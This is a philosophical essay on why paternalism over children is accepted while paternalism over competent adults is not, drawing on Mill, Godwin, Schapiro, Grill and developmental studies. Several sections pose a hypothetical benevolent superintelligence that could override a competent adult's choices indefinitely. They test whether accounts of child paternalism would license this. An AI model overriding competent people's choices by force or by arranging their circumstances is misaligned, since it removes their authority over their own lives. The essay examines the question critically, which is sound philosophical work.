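# Why paternalism over children is thought justified when paternalism over adults is not

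## Paternalism and the different treatment of children and adults

Paternalism is interference with a person, against or regardless of her will, for her own good. Sending an unwilling child to bed is paternalistic, and so is fining motorcyclists for riding without a helmet. Most people accept a great deal of paternalism towards children and very little towards adults who are competent by the ordinary standards of law and custom. Most philosophers who write on paternalism share that view but disagree about what justifies it.

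Samantha Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, isolates the difference in treatment with a case she calls Infected Foot. Two patients, aged 12 and 42, arrive at a hospital with identical foot infections. Each has a 50% chance of survival with antibiotics alone and a 99% chance with amputation. Both refuse the amputation because, although they recognise the risk to their lives, they would rather take their chances than lose a foot. The physician questions them and finds that both understand the probabilities, what death is, and that people live fairly normal lives with a prosthetic foot. Neither has a special athletic or professional reason for keeping the foot. The physician thinks both choices are poor, but tells the 42-year-old that the choice is morally hers to make and the 12-year-old that nobody is morally bound to respect a child's choice.

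Those two replies are close to actual practice. In the United States, Godwin notes, a legally competent adult generally has a constitutional right to refuse medical treatment, even if she will die without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives as a stock example the law that requires minors to have blood transfusions even when their religious beliefs forbid it.

An account of the difference has to permit overriding the child and forbid overriding the adult, and it is easy to give one that does only half of this. The gain of 49 percentage points doesn't explain the difference, because it is as much a reason to amputate the adult's foot as the child's. Nor does the fact that clear thinking is a reason to leave a patient alone, since the child thinks as clearly as the adult. Replying that the 12-year-old is a child only restates the judgment that needs explaining.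 In *Childhood and Personhood*, Tamar Schapiro (2003) asks what the idea of majority picks out that could divide people into two unequal classes, when nobody now thinks that sex, religion or ethnicity could do so.

Some writers accept only half of the verdict. Howard Cohen, a child liberationist whose view Schapiro discusses, thinks that adults may offer children help with their decisions but not impose it. Sarah Conly holds that adults are not much more rational than children and that we should treat them more like children. Godwin doubts that any difference in capacities can explain the physician's two replies.

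Godwin uses "children" to mean legal minors who can speak or sign in sentences that express specific preferences. This leaves out infants, who do not raise the same problem. Others must decide for an infant, but nobody can find out what she would accept, so they are not overriding a considered refusal.

### What makes an act paternalistic

Kalle Grill (2018), in *Paternalism towards Children*, breaks paternalism into some sort of interference, disregard for the person's will, and benevolent reason. Amputating the 12-year-old's foot over her protest has all three. If the surgeon operated only to stop the infection from spreading through the ward, the benevolent reason would be missing. If she freely gave informed agreement after talking to the physician, the surgeon would not be disregarding her will.

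The boundaries of each part are disputed. Everyone counts compulsion, coercion and deception as interference, and most authors now add withholding information and treating someone who is unconscious. Nudges are more contested. A nudge changes how options appear without removing any, as when a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level. A few philosophers count even rational persuasion as interference. Godwin counts only force or coercion.

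Liberals have often defined paternalism as concerning only conduct that affects nobody else. Grill rejects this restriction, partly because nearly everything a small child does affects her parents, so very little of what they do to her would count as paternalism.

Some writers hold that interference overrides a person's will only if she actually objects, while others think it enough that the interference goes ahead regardless of what she wants. The wider reading seems better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only that the person has not consented, and notes that she may not know anyone is interfering. If a guardian (whoever holds the power to override a person for her own good) quietly keeps her from ever facing a choice, the fact that she didn't protest does not mean the guardian respected her will.

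The benevolent reason for interfering with someone can rest on her own values. Grill counts it as paternalism to force someone to do what she thinks best when she lacks the willpower to do it. But he also thinks interference is easier to justify when it fits her own view of her good.

### Mill's principle and its exception

The modern debate starts from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill's liberty principle allows society to exercise power over a person against his will only to prevent him from harming others. His own good, whether physical or moral, is never enough to justify it. Other people may try to persuade him by reasoning or pleading with him, but they may not compel him or make him suffer for choosing otherwise.

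Mill then exempts children, an exception he thinks hardly needs stating. His doctrine covers only people "in the maturity of their faculties", and he lets the law fix the age. He argues that those who still need others' care must be protected from their own actions as well as from outside injury. For the same reason he exempts what he calls backward states of society, in which he considers a whole people to be in its "nonage", or legal minority. He holds that a despot such as Akbar or Charlemagne may properly rule such a people, so long as he aims at their improvement and achieves it.

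Few readers now would defend that last passage, but it states the terms of the exception more fully than the lines on children do. The ruler must be benevolent and effective. The exception ends once his subjects can be guided to their own improvement "by conviction or persuasion", and nothing in the passage restores it for a still wiser ruler.

Gerald Dworkin, in his essay *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in Mill for an absolute ban on paternalism over adults. The first is utilitarian. A person knows her own feelings and circumstances better than anyone else and cares more about how her life goes, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. Dworkin points out that this supports only a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban. The second argument rests on the value of choosing for oneself, whether or not the choice is wise. (Mill officially rests everything on utility,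 though in a very broad sense of the word.) With human guardians, the two arguments mostly support the same conclusion. When someone else really does know better, the first loses force but the second still applies.

### Voluntary choices and competence

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill does allow one kind of interference with adults. Suppose a man is about to step on to a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Anyone may seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if he understands the danger and has the full use of his "reflecting faculty", other people should only warn him.

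Joel Feinberg, probably the most important anti-paternalist of the twentieth century, used cases like this one to distinguish soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are not substantially voluntary, from hard paternalism, which also overrides voluntary ones. Jessica Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, warns that some authors use "soft" to mean helping people towards goals they have set themselves, but she keeps to Feinberg's sense, now the standard one. Feinberg thought soft paternalism permissible because a choice made in ignorance or under duress does not really come from the person who makes it.

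Grill shows that we cannot simply assume that all paternalism towards children is soft. Feinberg lists five things that can make a choice less than voluntary: a lack of basic competence, coercion, manipulation, ignorance, and temporarily distorting circumstances such as exhaustion or drugs. Infants lack basic competence in Feinberg's sense, but older children do not. Exhaustion and drugs affect adults at least as much as children. Children may be coerced and manipulated more often, but partly because adults see so little wrong with treating them this way. Children also know less, though they tend to face simpler choices. Feinberg would require a 15-year-old who wants to invest in real estate to have a full, visceral grasp of what an irrevocable deal means over a lifetime, a standard that Grill thinks no adult could meet either.

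The appeal to ignorance also seems to fail in Godwin's case, since the 12-year-old knows the odds and the stakes. Unless her decision-making has some deeper defect that the physician's questions didn't reveal, amputating her foot is hard paternalism and must be justified as such.

Competence here means the ability to understand, weigh and carry out a choice well enough that others should let the person make it. Godwin uses the word only for a legal status and calls the underlying abilities "capacities". The two can differ, because the law can class someone as incompetent who has every ability her decision requires. Begon adds that no obvious point on the scale marks where competence begins, and that a society may draw the line in a way that confirms its existing distrust of certain groups.

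### Being consulted and having the last word

Adults listen to children, and a hospital would surely ask the 12-year-old what she wanted, but she would not have the decisive say. Schapiro describes this as the difference between a voice with "consultative" force and one with "authoritative" force. A child's opinion about what should happen to her is a proposal that some adult has to approve.

Schapiro gives the example of a father who sincerely asks his two-year-old daughter which pyjamas she would like to wear. If she picks a pair too thin for a cold night, he will first try to talk her out of it, but he is ready to insist. For Schapiro, that readiness makes the relation paternalistic even if he never forces her, because her say is a privilege he can withdraw. If he treated his wife this way, she would rightly complain that he was treating her like a child. Adults can also refuse help, such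 as life-saving treatment after an injury or lessons if they cannot read, whereas children must go to school whether they like it or not.

Justifying a single act of interference is different from justifying a standing practice that gives one group of people authority over another. Schapiro gives the example of a teacher of adult students who decides what the class will read next week. Even if the teacher is wrong about a book and a student has a better suggestion, the decision stands, because the student agreed to take part in a practice that gives the teacher the last word. So a justified practice can contain mistaken acts. It seems equally possible for each of a series of interferences to do the person some good while the standing power behind them remains unjustified. Children never agreed to the practice that governs them, which is why Schapiro thinks the practice itself needs defending.

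In the hospital case, the act is a single amputation. The practice is the rule that a 12-year-old's refusal does not bind her doctors, together with everything else adults manage for her, including her friends, diet, bedtime and religious upbringing. An account of the difference between children and adults has to justify this whole practice, so a good reason for one operation is not enough.

### Four accounts and one further case

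Philosophers give four competing accounts of why paternalism is justified over children but not over adults. According to the argument from incompetence, which Schapiro calls the proficiency argument, adults may override children's choices because children choose badly. According to her attributability argument, they may do so because children's choices are not yet fully their own, since children lack a settled will, meaning a stable set of values and principles from which to judge their desires. Defenders of interest protection hold that adults owe children mainly protection of their welfare and future, and only secondarily respect for their choices. According to the caretaker thesis, a guardian may make the choice the child would make if competent, or one the child would approve of as an adult.

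Each of these was worked out for human guardians, whose judgement is not much better than that of the adults they leave alone, and for children, who grow up. We can see how much depends on that setting by returning to the 42-year-old and making her guardian a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best human judgement in practically every field, including forecasting what will be good for a person. We stipulate four things about this case.

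- The superintelligence is benevolent. It has no interests that compete with hers, and it interferes only for her good.
- It judges her interests better than she does.
- It can override her, by force or by arranging her circumstances.
- Its power over her has no end date. There is no birthday on which she comes of age.

Nir Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes a person who is mistaken by a standard internal to her own evaluative point of view from one who is mistaken by a standard wholly external to it. Under the second stipulation, the superintelligence is the better judge by both standards, so she cannot reply that it is merely imposing its own idea of a good life. Nor can she use the "best judge" argument, which Thaddeus Pope lists among the strongest standard objections to hard paternalism. She might say that running her own life is part of what is good for her,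 and that may well be true. But an accurate and benevolent guardian would already have counted the loss of that control, and would override her only where the gain was larger.

Nothing else about her has changed. She is not depressed, deceived or confused, she has not consented to the arrangement, and she is competent by every ordinary test. On the usual view, the physician still may not touch her foot without her agreement. But the superintelligence can assess her reasons much as the physician assessed the 12-year-old's. It can find them perfectly clear and still judge the choice to be poor, with far better justification than any physician has.

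Each account then raises two questions. The first is whether its premise is true of her, for example that she chooses badly in the relevant sense or lacks a will of her own. If the premise is false of her, the account does not permit the superintelligence to override her, however much the superintelligence knows. The second is whether a guardian may hold power over someone only because that person will one day be free of it. If the premise is true of her and the power need not end, the account permits the superintelligence to overrule her for the rest of her life. If the power must end, the account can permit everything parents ordinarily do without permitting the superintelligence to rule her in this way.

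## Incompetence: the argument that children cannot yet choose well

The most familiar of the four accounts is that children are not yet good at running their own lives. Left to themselves, many would skip school, eat badly and play near the road, whereas most adults manage well enough. Schapiro thinks most recent defences of adult authority over children rely on this proficiency argument.

### From Locke to Scarre

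John Locke gave the argument its classic form in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He thought that children are not born in a state of full equality with adults but are meant to grow into it. In passages quoted in *Making Medical Decisions for Children* (Baines 2015), Locke compares parental rule to swaddling clothes, which support a weak infant until age and reason gradually loosen them and they drop off. He argues that giving a child "unrestrained liberty" before he has reason to guide him would abandon him among the brutes, and that this is why his parents have authority over him.

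A child's age matters to Locke only because freedom and reason normally develop together as the child grows. Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, calls this the Standard View and also finds it in recent writers. David Archard, for instance, thinks that denying children rights merely because they are young would be as arbitrary as denying rights to short people. If anything justifies the denial, it is that young people tend to lack competence.

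Mill's version of the argument is about welfare. As Franklin-Hall explains it, Mill reverses his utilitarian case for leaving adults alone. He argues that children have little experience of the world or themselves and reason imperfectly, so they are poor judges of their own good and stand to gain when someone else decides.

In 1972 Gerald Dworkin argued that children lack some emotional as well as cognitive capacities. For example, a child finds it very hard to put off gratification for any length of time. Dworkin treated how well children understand their interests as an empirical question, though he had little doubt that they understand them badly. Because of these deficiencies, and because some dangers may do permanent damage, he thought parents have a duty to restrict a child's freedom as well as permission to do so. Geoffrey Scarre made a more sweeping claim in 1980. As Grill reports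 it, Scarre held that children are irrational as a class because they cannot make systematic plans for their own future, and that this irrationality justifies a general regime of paternalism.

These writers don't all mean the same thing by choosing well. Schapiro finds three standards in the literature: prudence (protecting and advancing one's own interests), sound reasoning on any question, and sound moral reasoning. A critic can apply each of them to the conclusions a child reaches or to the way she reaches them. Locke seems to have had morality mainly in mind. On Franklin-Hall's reading, he would not trust a child with full freedom until the child could recognise other people's rights and his own duties. But paternalism concerns the person's own good, so the relevant standard is usually prudence, and in those terms the argument goes like this:

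1. Children lack some of the abilities that a person needs in order to choose well for herself.
2. Because of this, children whom nobody overrides will often make choices that do them serious or lasting harm.
3. Guardians can usually choose better for them, and do more good than harm by imposing the better choice.
4. It is permissible to override a person for her own good when she lacks these abilities and the interference leaves her better off.
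5. So adults may override children.
6. Ordinary adults have these abilities, so nobody may override them.

The last step doesn't follow as it stands. Even if incapacity permits interference, other things may permit it too. To protect adults, a defender has to add that others may override a person *only* when she lacks the abilities in question. Most of the problems described below come from combining that stronger principle with the usual views that paternalism is permissible over children and impermissible over adults.

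### What a bad choice permits

Schapiro points out that even if Dworkin and Scarre describe the facts correctly, nothing yet follows about what anyone may do to a child. She complains that people who write about childhood focus on how well children reason and leave the moral principle undefended.

One possible defence of paternalism over children is consequentialist, holding that a practice is justified if it produces the best results overall. Schapiro cites Laura Purdy's *In Their Best Interest?* (1992) as a recent argument of this kind. A consequentialist has to show that paternalism prevents more suffering than it causes, counting the frustration it causes children who want to act freely. She also has to show that the same reasoning supports leaving adults alone, even though adults differ a good deal in how well they deliberate, and this looks harder. Franklin-Hall notes that behavioural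 psychologists have found ordinary people to be bad at judging probabilities and at predicting how strong or lasting their feelings will be. A principle based only on welfare would therefore probably permit much more interference with adults than liberals accept.

Howard Cohen rejects the consequentialist principle altogether. In *Equal Rights for Children* (1980) he grants that children deliberate less well than adults, but denies that this affects whether they are entitled to decide. He compares the child to an adult who faces a complicated legal or financial decision without the necessary training, and who can hire an adviser but is free to ignore the advice. Cohen would give children such agents from a very young age. Schapiro interprets him as treating poor deliberation like blindness, as a fact about a person's circumstances and not her standing, which gives others no right to force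 help on someone who doesn't want it.

Robert Noggle's *Special Agents* (2002) develops a similar idea about borrowing capacities. He thinks fiduciary relationships, such as a client's with her lawyer, exist mainly so that people can borrow an expert's abilities for a particular purpose. A child lacks many more abilities than a client does, so it seems natural to think of her as borrowing more widely from her parents. Unlike a client, who can dismiss her lawyer, a child usually cannot reject her mother's judgement when she dislikes the result, and Cohen asks why she can't.

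Cohen's proposal seems most plausible for children old enough to know that they need help. A four-year-old who runs into the road after a ball has no time to consult an adviser. Cohen could still let a parent grab him, since he doesn't want to be run over, and the same reasoning lets anyone grab the man at Mill's bridge. School is a harder case, because an eight-year-old may listen to excellent advice about the value of arithmetic and still prefer to stay at home for years.

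Baines, drawing on Purdy, replies that children who are free from adult control now are less likely to develop the skills and self-control they will need to direct their own lives later. This is probably true, and it is a strong reason to want children in school. But it again defends paternalism by its results, and the same reasoning would justify forcing reading lessons on an illiterate adult.

Schapiro suspects that many people use the consequentialist principle for children and something like Cohen's for adults. On this view, a child's right to decide depends on whether her choices turn out well, but an adult's does not. Schapiro calls this position "not obviously coherent" and looks for a difference between children and adults other than proficiency. Defenders of the proficiency argument instead have to explain why the quality of a choice should matter so much more at one age than at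 another.

### Deciding, and carrying out the decision

Choosing well takes at least two abilities, and a person can have either without the other. Godwin distinguishes decision-making capacities, which enable someone to reach a decision that serves her interests, from executive capacities, which enable her to carry it out. When we say that children can't choose rationally, we are claiming that they lack decision-making capacities, and when we say that they can't take care of themselves, we are claiming that they lack executive ones.

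She illustrates the distinction with a town run by a paternalistic official. He has compelling evidence that three townspeople will develop type 2 diabetes unless they give up their sugary diets. He can issue an injunction ordering a person to agree to a new diet, and he can enter a person's name in a database of people to whom merchants may not sell sugary food, both of which are humiliating.

Townsperson A wrongly believes that diet has nothing to do with diabetes, and the official's evidence does not change her mind. Her decision-making capacity has failed, at least on this subject. The official might reasonably conclude that the injunction and the database together would do her more good than harm.

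Townsperson B looks at the evidence, weighs her health against her enjoyment of sweets and agrees to change. But she has poor impulse control and will go on buying cakes against her better judgement. Forcing her to agree would be pointless, since she agrees already. The database would help her. If she asks to be on it, adding her isn't paternalism. But she may refuse, because a person can think a decision correct and still dislike the measures that would make her keep to it.

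Townsperson C accepts the evidence and changes her diet without help. Either measure would humiliate her without benefiting her. The official has no reason to interfere because she is capable of making the change herself. Godwin thinks capacities generally matter to paternalism in this way, by removing the reason for it.

Dworkin had drawn a similar distinction among smokers. One smoker doesn't know how cigarettes affect life expectancy, and for him Dworkin recommends education and warnings. Another knows the facts and wants to stop but lacks the willpower. Dworkin sees no theoretical difficulty with coercing him, since it would only help him carry out his own goals, except that many smokers don't want to stop. A third knows the facts but discounts a distant danger, and interfering with him would impose a good that he currently rejects. Dworkin admits that he himself makes roughly the same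 calculation about seat belts as everyone else, yet doesn't fasten his.

Dworkin with his seat belt is in much the same position as Townsperson B, and nobody would infer from this one failure that he needs a guardian. The capacities that matter in these examples are specific to particular tasks, and a person may have them for some tasks and lack them for others. A child who can keep out of traffic without anyone holding her hand has the capacities for that task, and as Godwin points out, some adults cannot do what most children do easily, such as refrain from smoking.

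### Godwin's dilemma

More adults than children are like Townsperson C, and in more areas of life. The proficiency argument therefore explains why adults need to be overridden less often, but not why others should leave alone an adult who is like A or B.

Godwin argues the point with a case she calls Unhealthy Diet. Two adults, Abby and Betsy, and two children, Cathy and Dorothy, all eat in a way that exposes them to the same illness. Mild coercion would certainly make all four change their diets. An educational webpage would be enough for Betsy and Dorothy, who have better self-control, but would have no effect on Abby and Cathy. If the relevant capacities are what matter, nobody should coerce Betsy or Dorothy, because the webpage would be enough. And if it is permissible to coerce Cathy, it should also be permissible to coerce Abby, who has the same weakness, faces the same danger and would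 gain the same benefit.

Most people would resist that conclusion. They would sort the four by age, and many would let a parent control Dorothy's diet too. Yet when asked to justify sorting people by age, they normally mention children's incapacities. This creates a dilemma, because anyone who appeals to capacities to justify treating children differently has to sort everyone by capacity, and doing so doesn't separate children from adults.

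Adults like Abby matter even if they are rare, because the question of overriding an adult tends to come up when she seems unable to look after her own interests. The right to refuse treatment lets patients reject what medical experts think essential to their health, and it would be worth little if patients had it only when they followed the experts' advice. Godwin also mentions areas in which adults normally fail. Most adults who diet to lose weight eventually regain it, so by her test most adults who want to be thinner lack the executive capacity to become so. Yet hardly anyone concludes that the state should control what they eat, while a parent controlling a child's diet is a standard example of the least objectionable kind of paternalism.

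The case of the infected foot, with which Godwin introduced the problem, is harder still for the proficiency argument. Both patients make the same choice for the same reason, so the physician can't say that the adult exercised a better capacity. The adult may well be more capable in other ways, such as managing money, but it is unclear why that should protect her refusal of an amputation.

### Whether children's incapacity is pervasive

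One reply is that children's incompetence is far more general than an adult's occasional lapses. The man at Mill's bridge has made a simple mistake, which a passer-by can correct in a sentence. Franklin-Hall, setting out Feinberg's position, contrasts him with children, whose inexperience and weak self-control affect their choices in general. The only real remedy is for them to grow up. On this view, it makes sense to give a child a guardian but an adult at most a warning or a brief restraint.

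This account describes a three-year-old well, but Godwin objects that it can't cover everyone we call a child. She distinguishes a strong claim, that children lack some general ability, from a weak one, that they have less of it. Only the strong claim would separate children from adults as classes, because the weak claim puts both on the same scale, and some adults also plan badly for old age and cannot resist temptation. So the age at which children acquire these abilities matters a good deal.

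Some of the abilities needed to choose well appear very early. Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff (2005) described possible future situations to children aged three, four and five, and asked them to choose the items that would meet their bodily needs there. Godwin reports that 74% of the three-year-olds, 91% of the four-year-olds and 97% of the five-year-olds chose correctly. Nearly all the four- and five-year-olds also explained their choices by how they expected to feel. These results count against the claim that children cannot think about their future interests at all, though it may hold for the very youngest. Picking useful items for an imagined situation is much simpler than planning a career, however, and the results do not show that a five-year-old can weigh one decade against another.

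Medical decisions are closer to the choices philosophers argue about. In *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (1982), Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell gave 96 people, 24 each at ages 9, 14, 18 and 21, hypothetical treatment dilemmas about diabetes, epilepsy, depression and bedwetting. The 14-year-olds generally did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds understood and reasoned about the information less well, but the treatments they preferred were about as reasonable as those older participants chose.

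That last result shows why "choosing badly" needs a precise meaning, since the 9-year-olds reached reasonable conclusions but didn't reason well. With only 24 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between 14-year-olds and adults. The participants also didn't have to live with their decisions.

Irma Hein and colleagues (2014), writing in *JAMA Pediatrics*, studied 161 patients aged 6 to 18 who were eligible for clinical research. They assessed the patients' competence to consent to it with a structured interview originally developed for adults, and compared the results with expert judgements. Competence was unlikely below 9.6 years and probable above 11.2, and the best single cut-off was 10.4. A critic might want a higher standard for deciding whether to lose a foot than for deciding whether to join a study, because the stakes are higher, but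 Godwin's 12-year-old is still above the cut-off that Hein's team found.

Both of these studies tested understanding and reasoning in fairly calm conditions, so they provide little evidence about what young people do when they are excited, frightened or among friends. In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) studied 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 from 11 countries. They measured the cognitive capacity that underlies logical thinking and, separately, what they call psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in the face of emotional, exciting or risky stimuli. Cognitive capacity reached adult levels at around 16, but psychosocial maturity did so only after 18. The study cannot show how any one person develops, because it compared people of different ages and did not follow the same people as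 they grew up. However, the size and spread of the sample make it unlikely that the gap is peculiar to American teenagers.

The gap corresponds fairly well to Godwin's two capacities. A 16-year-old may be fully able to make a decision but less able to stick to it when she is out with friends. This is the proficiency argument's best case for continuing paternalism into the later teens, at least over driving, drinking and other things people do in company. Icenogle and colleagues suggest a lower legal age where reasoning matters most and a higher one where self-restraint does. But their results cover young adults too. If self-restraint is still developing after 18, many legal adults lack some of the executive capacity whose absence was supposed to justify overriding a teenager, yet the law lets them make their own choices.

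### The overlap between adolescents and adults

Averages hide how widely people of the same age differ. David Moshman, whose review of research on adolescent development Franklin-Hall quotes at length, knows of no form or level of knowledge that is routine among adults but rare among adolescents. He finds that people vary enormously after about age 12, and that age explains surprisingly little of the variation. He suggests that it may be better to regard adolescence as the first phase of adulthood.

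Not everyone reads the evidence this way. Baines cites Piker, who holds that older adolescents' capacity to make decisions is well developed and not significantly different from that of adults, and Partridge, who thinks the psychological and neurological data point the other way. Icenogle's results suggest that they may partly be talking about different capacities. The evidence is mixed even on risk, where the stereotype of the reckless teenager is strongest. Franklin-Hall mentions a study by Millstein and Halpern-Felsher in which adolescents were more averse to risk than young adults.

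Under the proficiency argument, a person is exempt from paternalism once her abilities reach a certain threshold. A high threshold, one that required her to appreciate long-term consequences fully and never act on impulse, would exclude most teenagers but also a great many normal adults. A threshold low enough to include nearly all adults would include most adolescents as well. Franklin-Hall argues that a liberal society has to choose the low threshold, because it wants to recognise all normal adults as equals, and must then apply it to everyone.

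Grill adds that the years around the age of majority do not seem special in the development of prudence. It is not clear that the gap in prudence between a 15-year-old and a 20-year-old is larger than the gap between a 20-year-old and a 35-year-old, or between a reflective, well-educated adult and one who is neither. Treating children and adults so differently would make more sense if adults had reached a maximum level of prudence, but they haven't.

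Grill also offers a counterexample to Scarre's view that people who cannot plan systematically have no claim to decide for themselves. An adult, perhaps one with a medical condition, might live entirely in the moment, absorbed by one interest and then another, with no overall plan. Grill doesn't think this would entitle anyone to disregard the adult's will, and if it wouldn't, the same trait in a child can't be enough either. *Rationality and Paternalism* (1982), a reply to Scarre in the same journal, likewise treats Scarre's argument as an attempt to prop up the moral importance of the distinction between adults and children.

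The overlap therefore weakens the argument most for adolescents aged about 14 to 18. We still treat them very paternalistically, though seldom by physical force, and Franklin-Hall lists some of the indirect means. We deny them the right to keep their own home, which leaves them under adult supervision, and we limit their freedom to work and make contracts, which leaves them dependent on their parents' money. Where the law no longer compels them to go to school, their families usually press them hard to go.

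Much of this aims at more than protecting them from harm. Parents and teachers want young people to acquire discipline, knowledge and good character, far beyond the minimum that an adult needs in order to be left in peace. Franklin-Hall calls the resulting conflict the Dilemma of Liberal Education. If minimal competence gives a person the right to run her own life, adults must give up their authority at 14 or 15, just when the more ambitious part of her education is getting under way. If they keep it, they hold her to a standard that they would never apply to each other. (His own way out appeals to the stage of life an adolescent has reached and gives up on competence as the decisive difference.)

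### Age as a workable proxy

Defenders of an age limit may accept all this and reply that the law has to draw lines. No state can examine every citizen's judgement before every decision, and individual testing would be expensive, unreliable and easy for officials to abuse. Age is easy to check, hard to dispute and at least correlated with competence. Feinberg and Archard both defend age limits partly on these grounds.

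The proxy argument clearly has some merit, since age predicted competence well among 6- to 18-year-olds in Hein's study. A hospital that knew only its patients' dates of birth could reasonably rely on them. But the cut-off that worked best was between 10 and 11. If the proxy argument is right, it supports setting the age limit where age best predicts competence, which for some medical decisions is well below 18.

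Baines is not worried by the objection that any particular age limit is arbitrary. He says we can move the line if it is in the wrong place, and that some people will always fall on the wrong side of it. That seems a fair answer to the child liberationists he is discussing, who wanted to abolish the line. It is less useful against Godwin, because her complaint is about cases in which we know more than the person's age. The physician in her example has already questioned both patients, so it is odd to go back to using age as a proxy for their competence.

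Institutions often do measure capacity directly. Godwin's examples are driving tests and guardianship hearings, in which a court decides whether an elderly or disabled adult can manage her own affairs, sometimes limiting the guardian's power to the things she can't do. But the law generally offers such individual assessment only to people above a certain age. Godwin infers that we use age because we already think the difference between children and adults is a proper basis for treating them differently, which is what the proxy was meant to justify, and not because age is the best available evidence of capacity. Courts do sometimes look past a minor's age. Baines describes *Smith v Seibly* (1967), in which a married 18-year-old with a child consented to a vasectomy, later sued on the ground that his consent could not count when the age of majority was 21, and lost.

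Franklin-Hall has two further objections. The first is that liberals would not accept limits on basic liberties based on race, sex or class merely because those traits were weakly correlated with some ability, so they must explain why a weak correlation is enough for 17-year-olds. The second is that even if the state needs to use age as a proxy for ability, parents do not, because they know their own children and can adjust what they permit to what each child can do.

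The law may instead be waiting, as a precaution, until the slowest normal developers have caught up. That would explain why the age of majority is so much higher than the ages in the medical studies, but it reverses the usual burden of proof. Dworkin thought it better that ten men should ruin themselves than that one should unjustly lose his liberty. A late age of majority takes liberty from many competent adolescents to protect a few incompetent ones, so anyone who accepts Dworkin's ratio for adults needs a reason to abandon it for 16-year-olds.

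The proxy argument still supports a general presumption in favour of interfering with young children, among whom age and incompetence are strongly correlated, and it may support rules about alcohol or driving in the later teens. But it can't support a general licence to ignore a young person's refusal when she is already known to be competent.

### One standard for children and adults

If capacities don't divide children from adults, consistency seems to require changing how we treat one group or the other. Cohen and the child liberationists would give children the freedom that adults have. Sarah Conly, writing in 2012, would instead treat adults more as we now treat children. As Grill reports her argument, we respect people's autonomous choices because we presume that people are rational. Behavioural research has shown that this presumption is false, because we are weak-willed and suggestible,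 and our preferences shift with how others present the options. Conly concludes that it was a mistake to believe we should not interfere with autonomous actions.

Conly at least accepts what the proficiency argument implies about adults. If bad choices permit interference with a child, and adults make the same kind of bad choices, then interference with adults is permitted too. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to doubt that adults are immune from interference because they choose well.

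Grill develops that doubt by noting that Mill also valued individuality and self-creation, and that people can make a life of their own without being especially prudent. In light of the psychological findings, we might therefore conclude that what we have good reason to respect in adults is less impressive than we had supposed, and still go on respecting it. But if an adult's will deserves respect even when it is confused and short-sighted, it becomes harder to deny the same respect to a child's. Grill estimates that most children from about the age of seven have a will that works in much the same way as an adult's.

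He concludes that both groups fall under a single standard. A child's will counts for something, as an adult's does, and anyone who wants to override either must justify it in the particular case. He therefore rejects any blanket permission to override children. Interference will be justified more often for children, because they are typically less prudent and so gain more from it, and because in some respects it does them less harm. Godwin's position is similar. She doesn't think paternalism is always wrong, and would allow someone to take a gun away from an adult on the verge of an impulsive suicide. But she insists that our reasons for interfering with one person should apply to anybody in the same situation.

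A single standard for children and adults seems the most defensible version of the proficiency argument. It explains why parents may control nearly everything a toddler does and why their authority should shrink as she grows, without depending on a sudden change at 18. But it gives up the idea that competent adults have a special immunity from paternalism. On Grill's account, the difference between a child and an adult is one of degree, and it depends on how much good interference would do as well as on the person's own characteristics. An adult whose guardian could reliably do her much more good than human guardians can would have weaker protection, even if her own abilities had not declined.

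## Whether adults would count as incompetent beside a superintelligence

Adults are used to seeing themselves as more capable than children. Francis Schrag (1977), in *The Child in the Moral Order*, tries to disturb that habit by describing the Namuh, a society that a Flemish explorer supposedly discovered in the early 1700s. One class, the Tluda, are on average strong, intelligent and knowledgeable, while the other, the Dlihc, are mostly weak, ignorant and dim-witted. The Tluda feed and protect the Dlihc of their own household. In return, the Dlihc must obey them, adopt the household's religion and keep within limits that may change from day to day. The Tluda also punish them, often on flimsy evidence and without a fair hearing. They tell the explorer that the Dlihc cannot choose what is best for themselves, that the punishments show love and concern, and that the Dlihc are eventually emancipated,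 though he sees this happen only once in his two months there.

Schrag expects his readers to condemn the Namuh, even if emancipation does come after some years or decades. But the names are spelled backwards. The Namuh are humans, and the two classes are adults and children.

### A class above the adults

Schrag looked for a trait that would justify treating children and adults so differently. It had to separate older people from younger ones fairly sharply, bear on whether someone needs a guardian, and appear near the usual age of majority. Walking and talking help a person survive, but most children have the basics by six. Puberty comes closer to the right age but has no clear connection with paternalism. Reasoning is clearly connected with paternalism, but it improves gradually, and Schrag, like Grill, sees nothing special about the years around the age of majority.

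If ability increases gradually, there could be people more able than ordinary adults. Schrag imagines "farsighted individuals" who can see that in twenty years the rest of us will deeply regret our present choices about diet, conservation or family planning. Adults say much the same about a child who wants to leave school. He argues that if future happiness is the test, the farsighted may restrain everyone else. Gerald Dworkin's principle is that paternalism is justified only to preserve a wider range of freedom for the person. Schrag thinks this is not much better, because it might allow someone to ban certain foods now so that people have more choices after sixty.

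Godwin raises a similar question about the view that paternalism over children is justified because children typically have less of the relevant abilities than adults. If having less is enough, a group that surpassed average adults in some field could apparently override them in that field.

Schrag had two reasons for thinking this danger small. He saw no reason to doubt that most adults are the best judges of their own interests, and no reason to believe that benevolent guardians could be found for any who are not. He expected that guardians, lacking a parent's natural sympathy, would exploit the people in their care. Neither reason applies to the superintelligence in the test case, so a different argument is needed to justify leaving the 42-year-old in control of her own life.

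### Enough ability for the task

In *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), Daniel Wikler asked how average adults could be entitled to restrict the liberty of people with mild intellectual disabilities if a class of geniuses would not be entitled to restrict the liberty of average adults. The title uses the ordinary term of the time.

His answer depends on whether competence is comparative or a threshold. If it is comparative, a person is competent only in relation to somebody else, and the average adult is incompetent beside a genius. If it is a threshold, everyone with enough ability to do a task is equally competent at it, however much more ability some of them have. Someone who can work out from a timetable which bus will get her to work is competent to choose her bus. A mathematician who could redesign the bus network is no more competent to make that choice, and has no authority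 over it.

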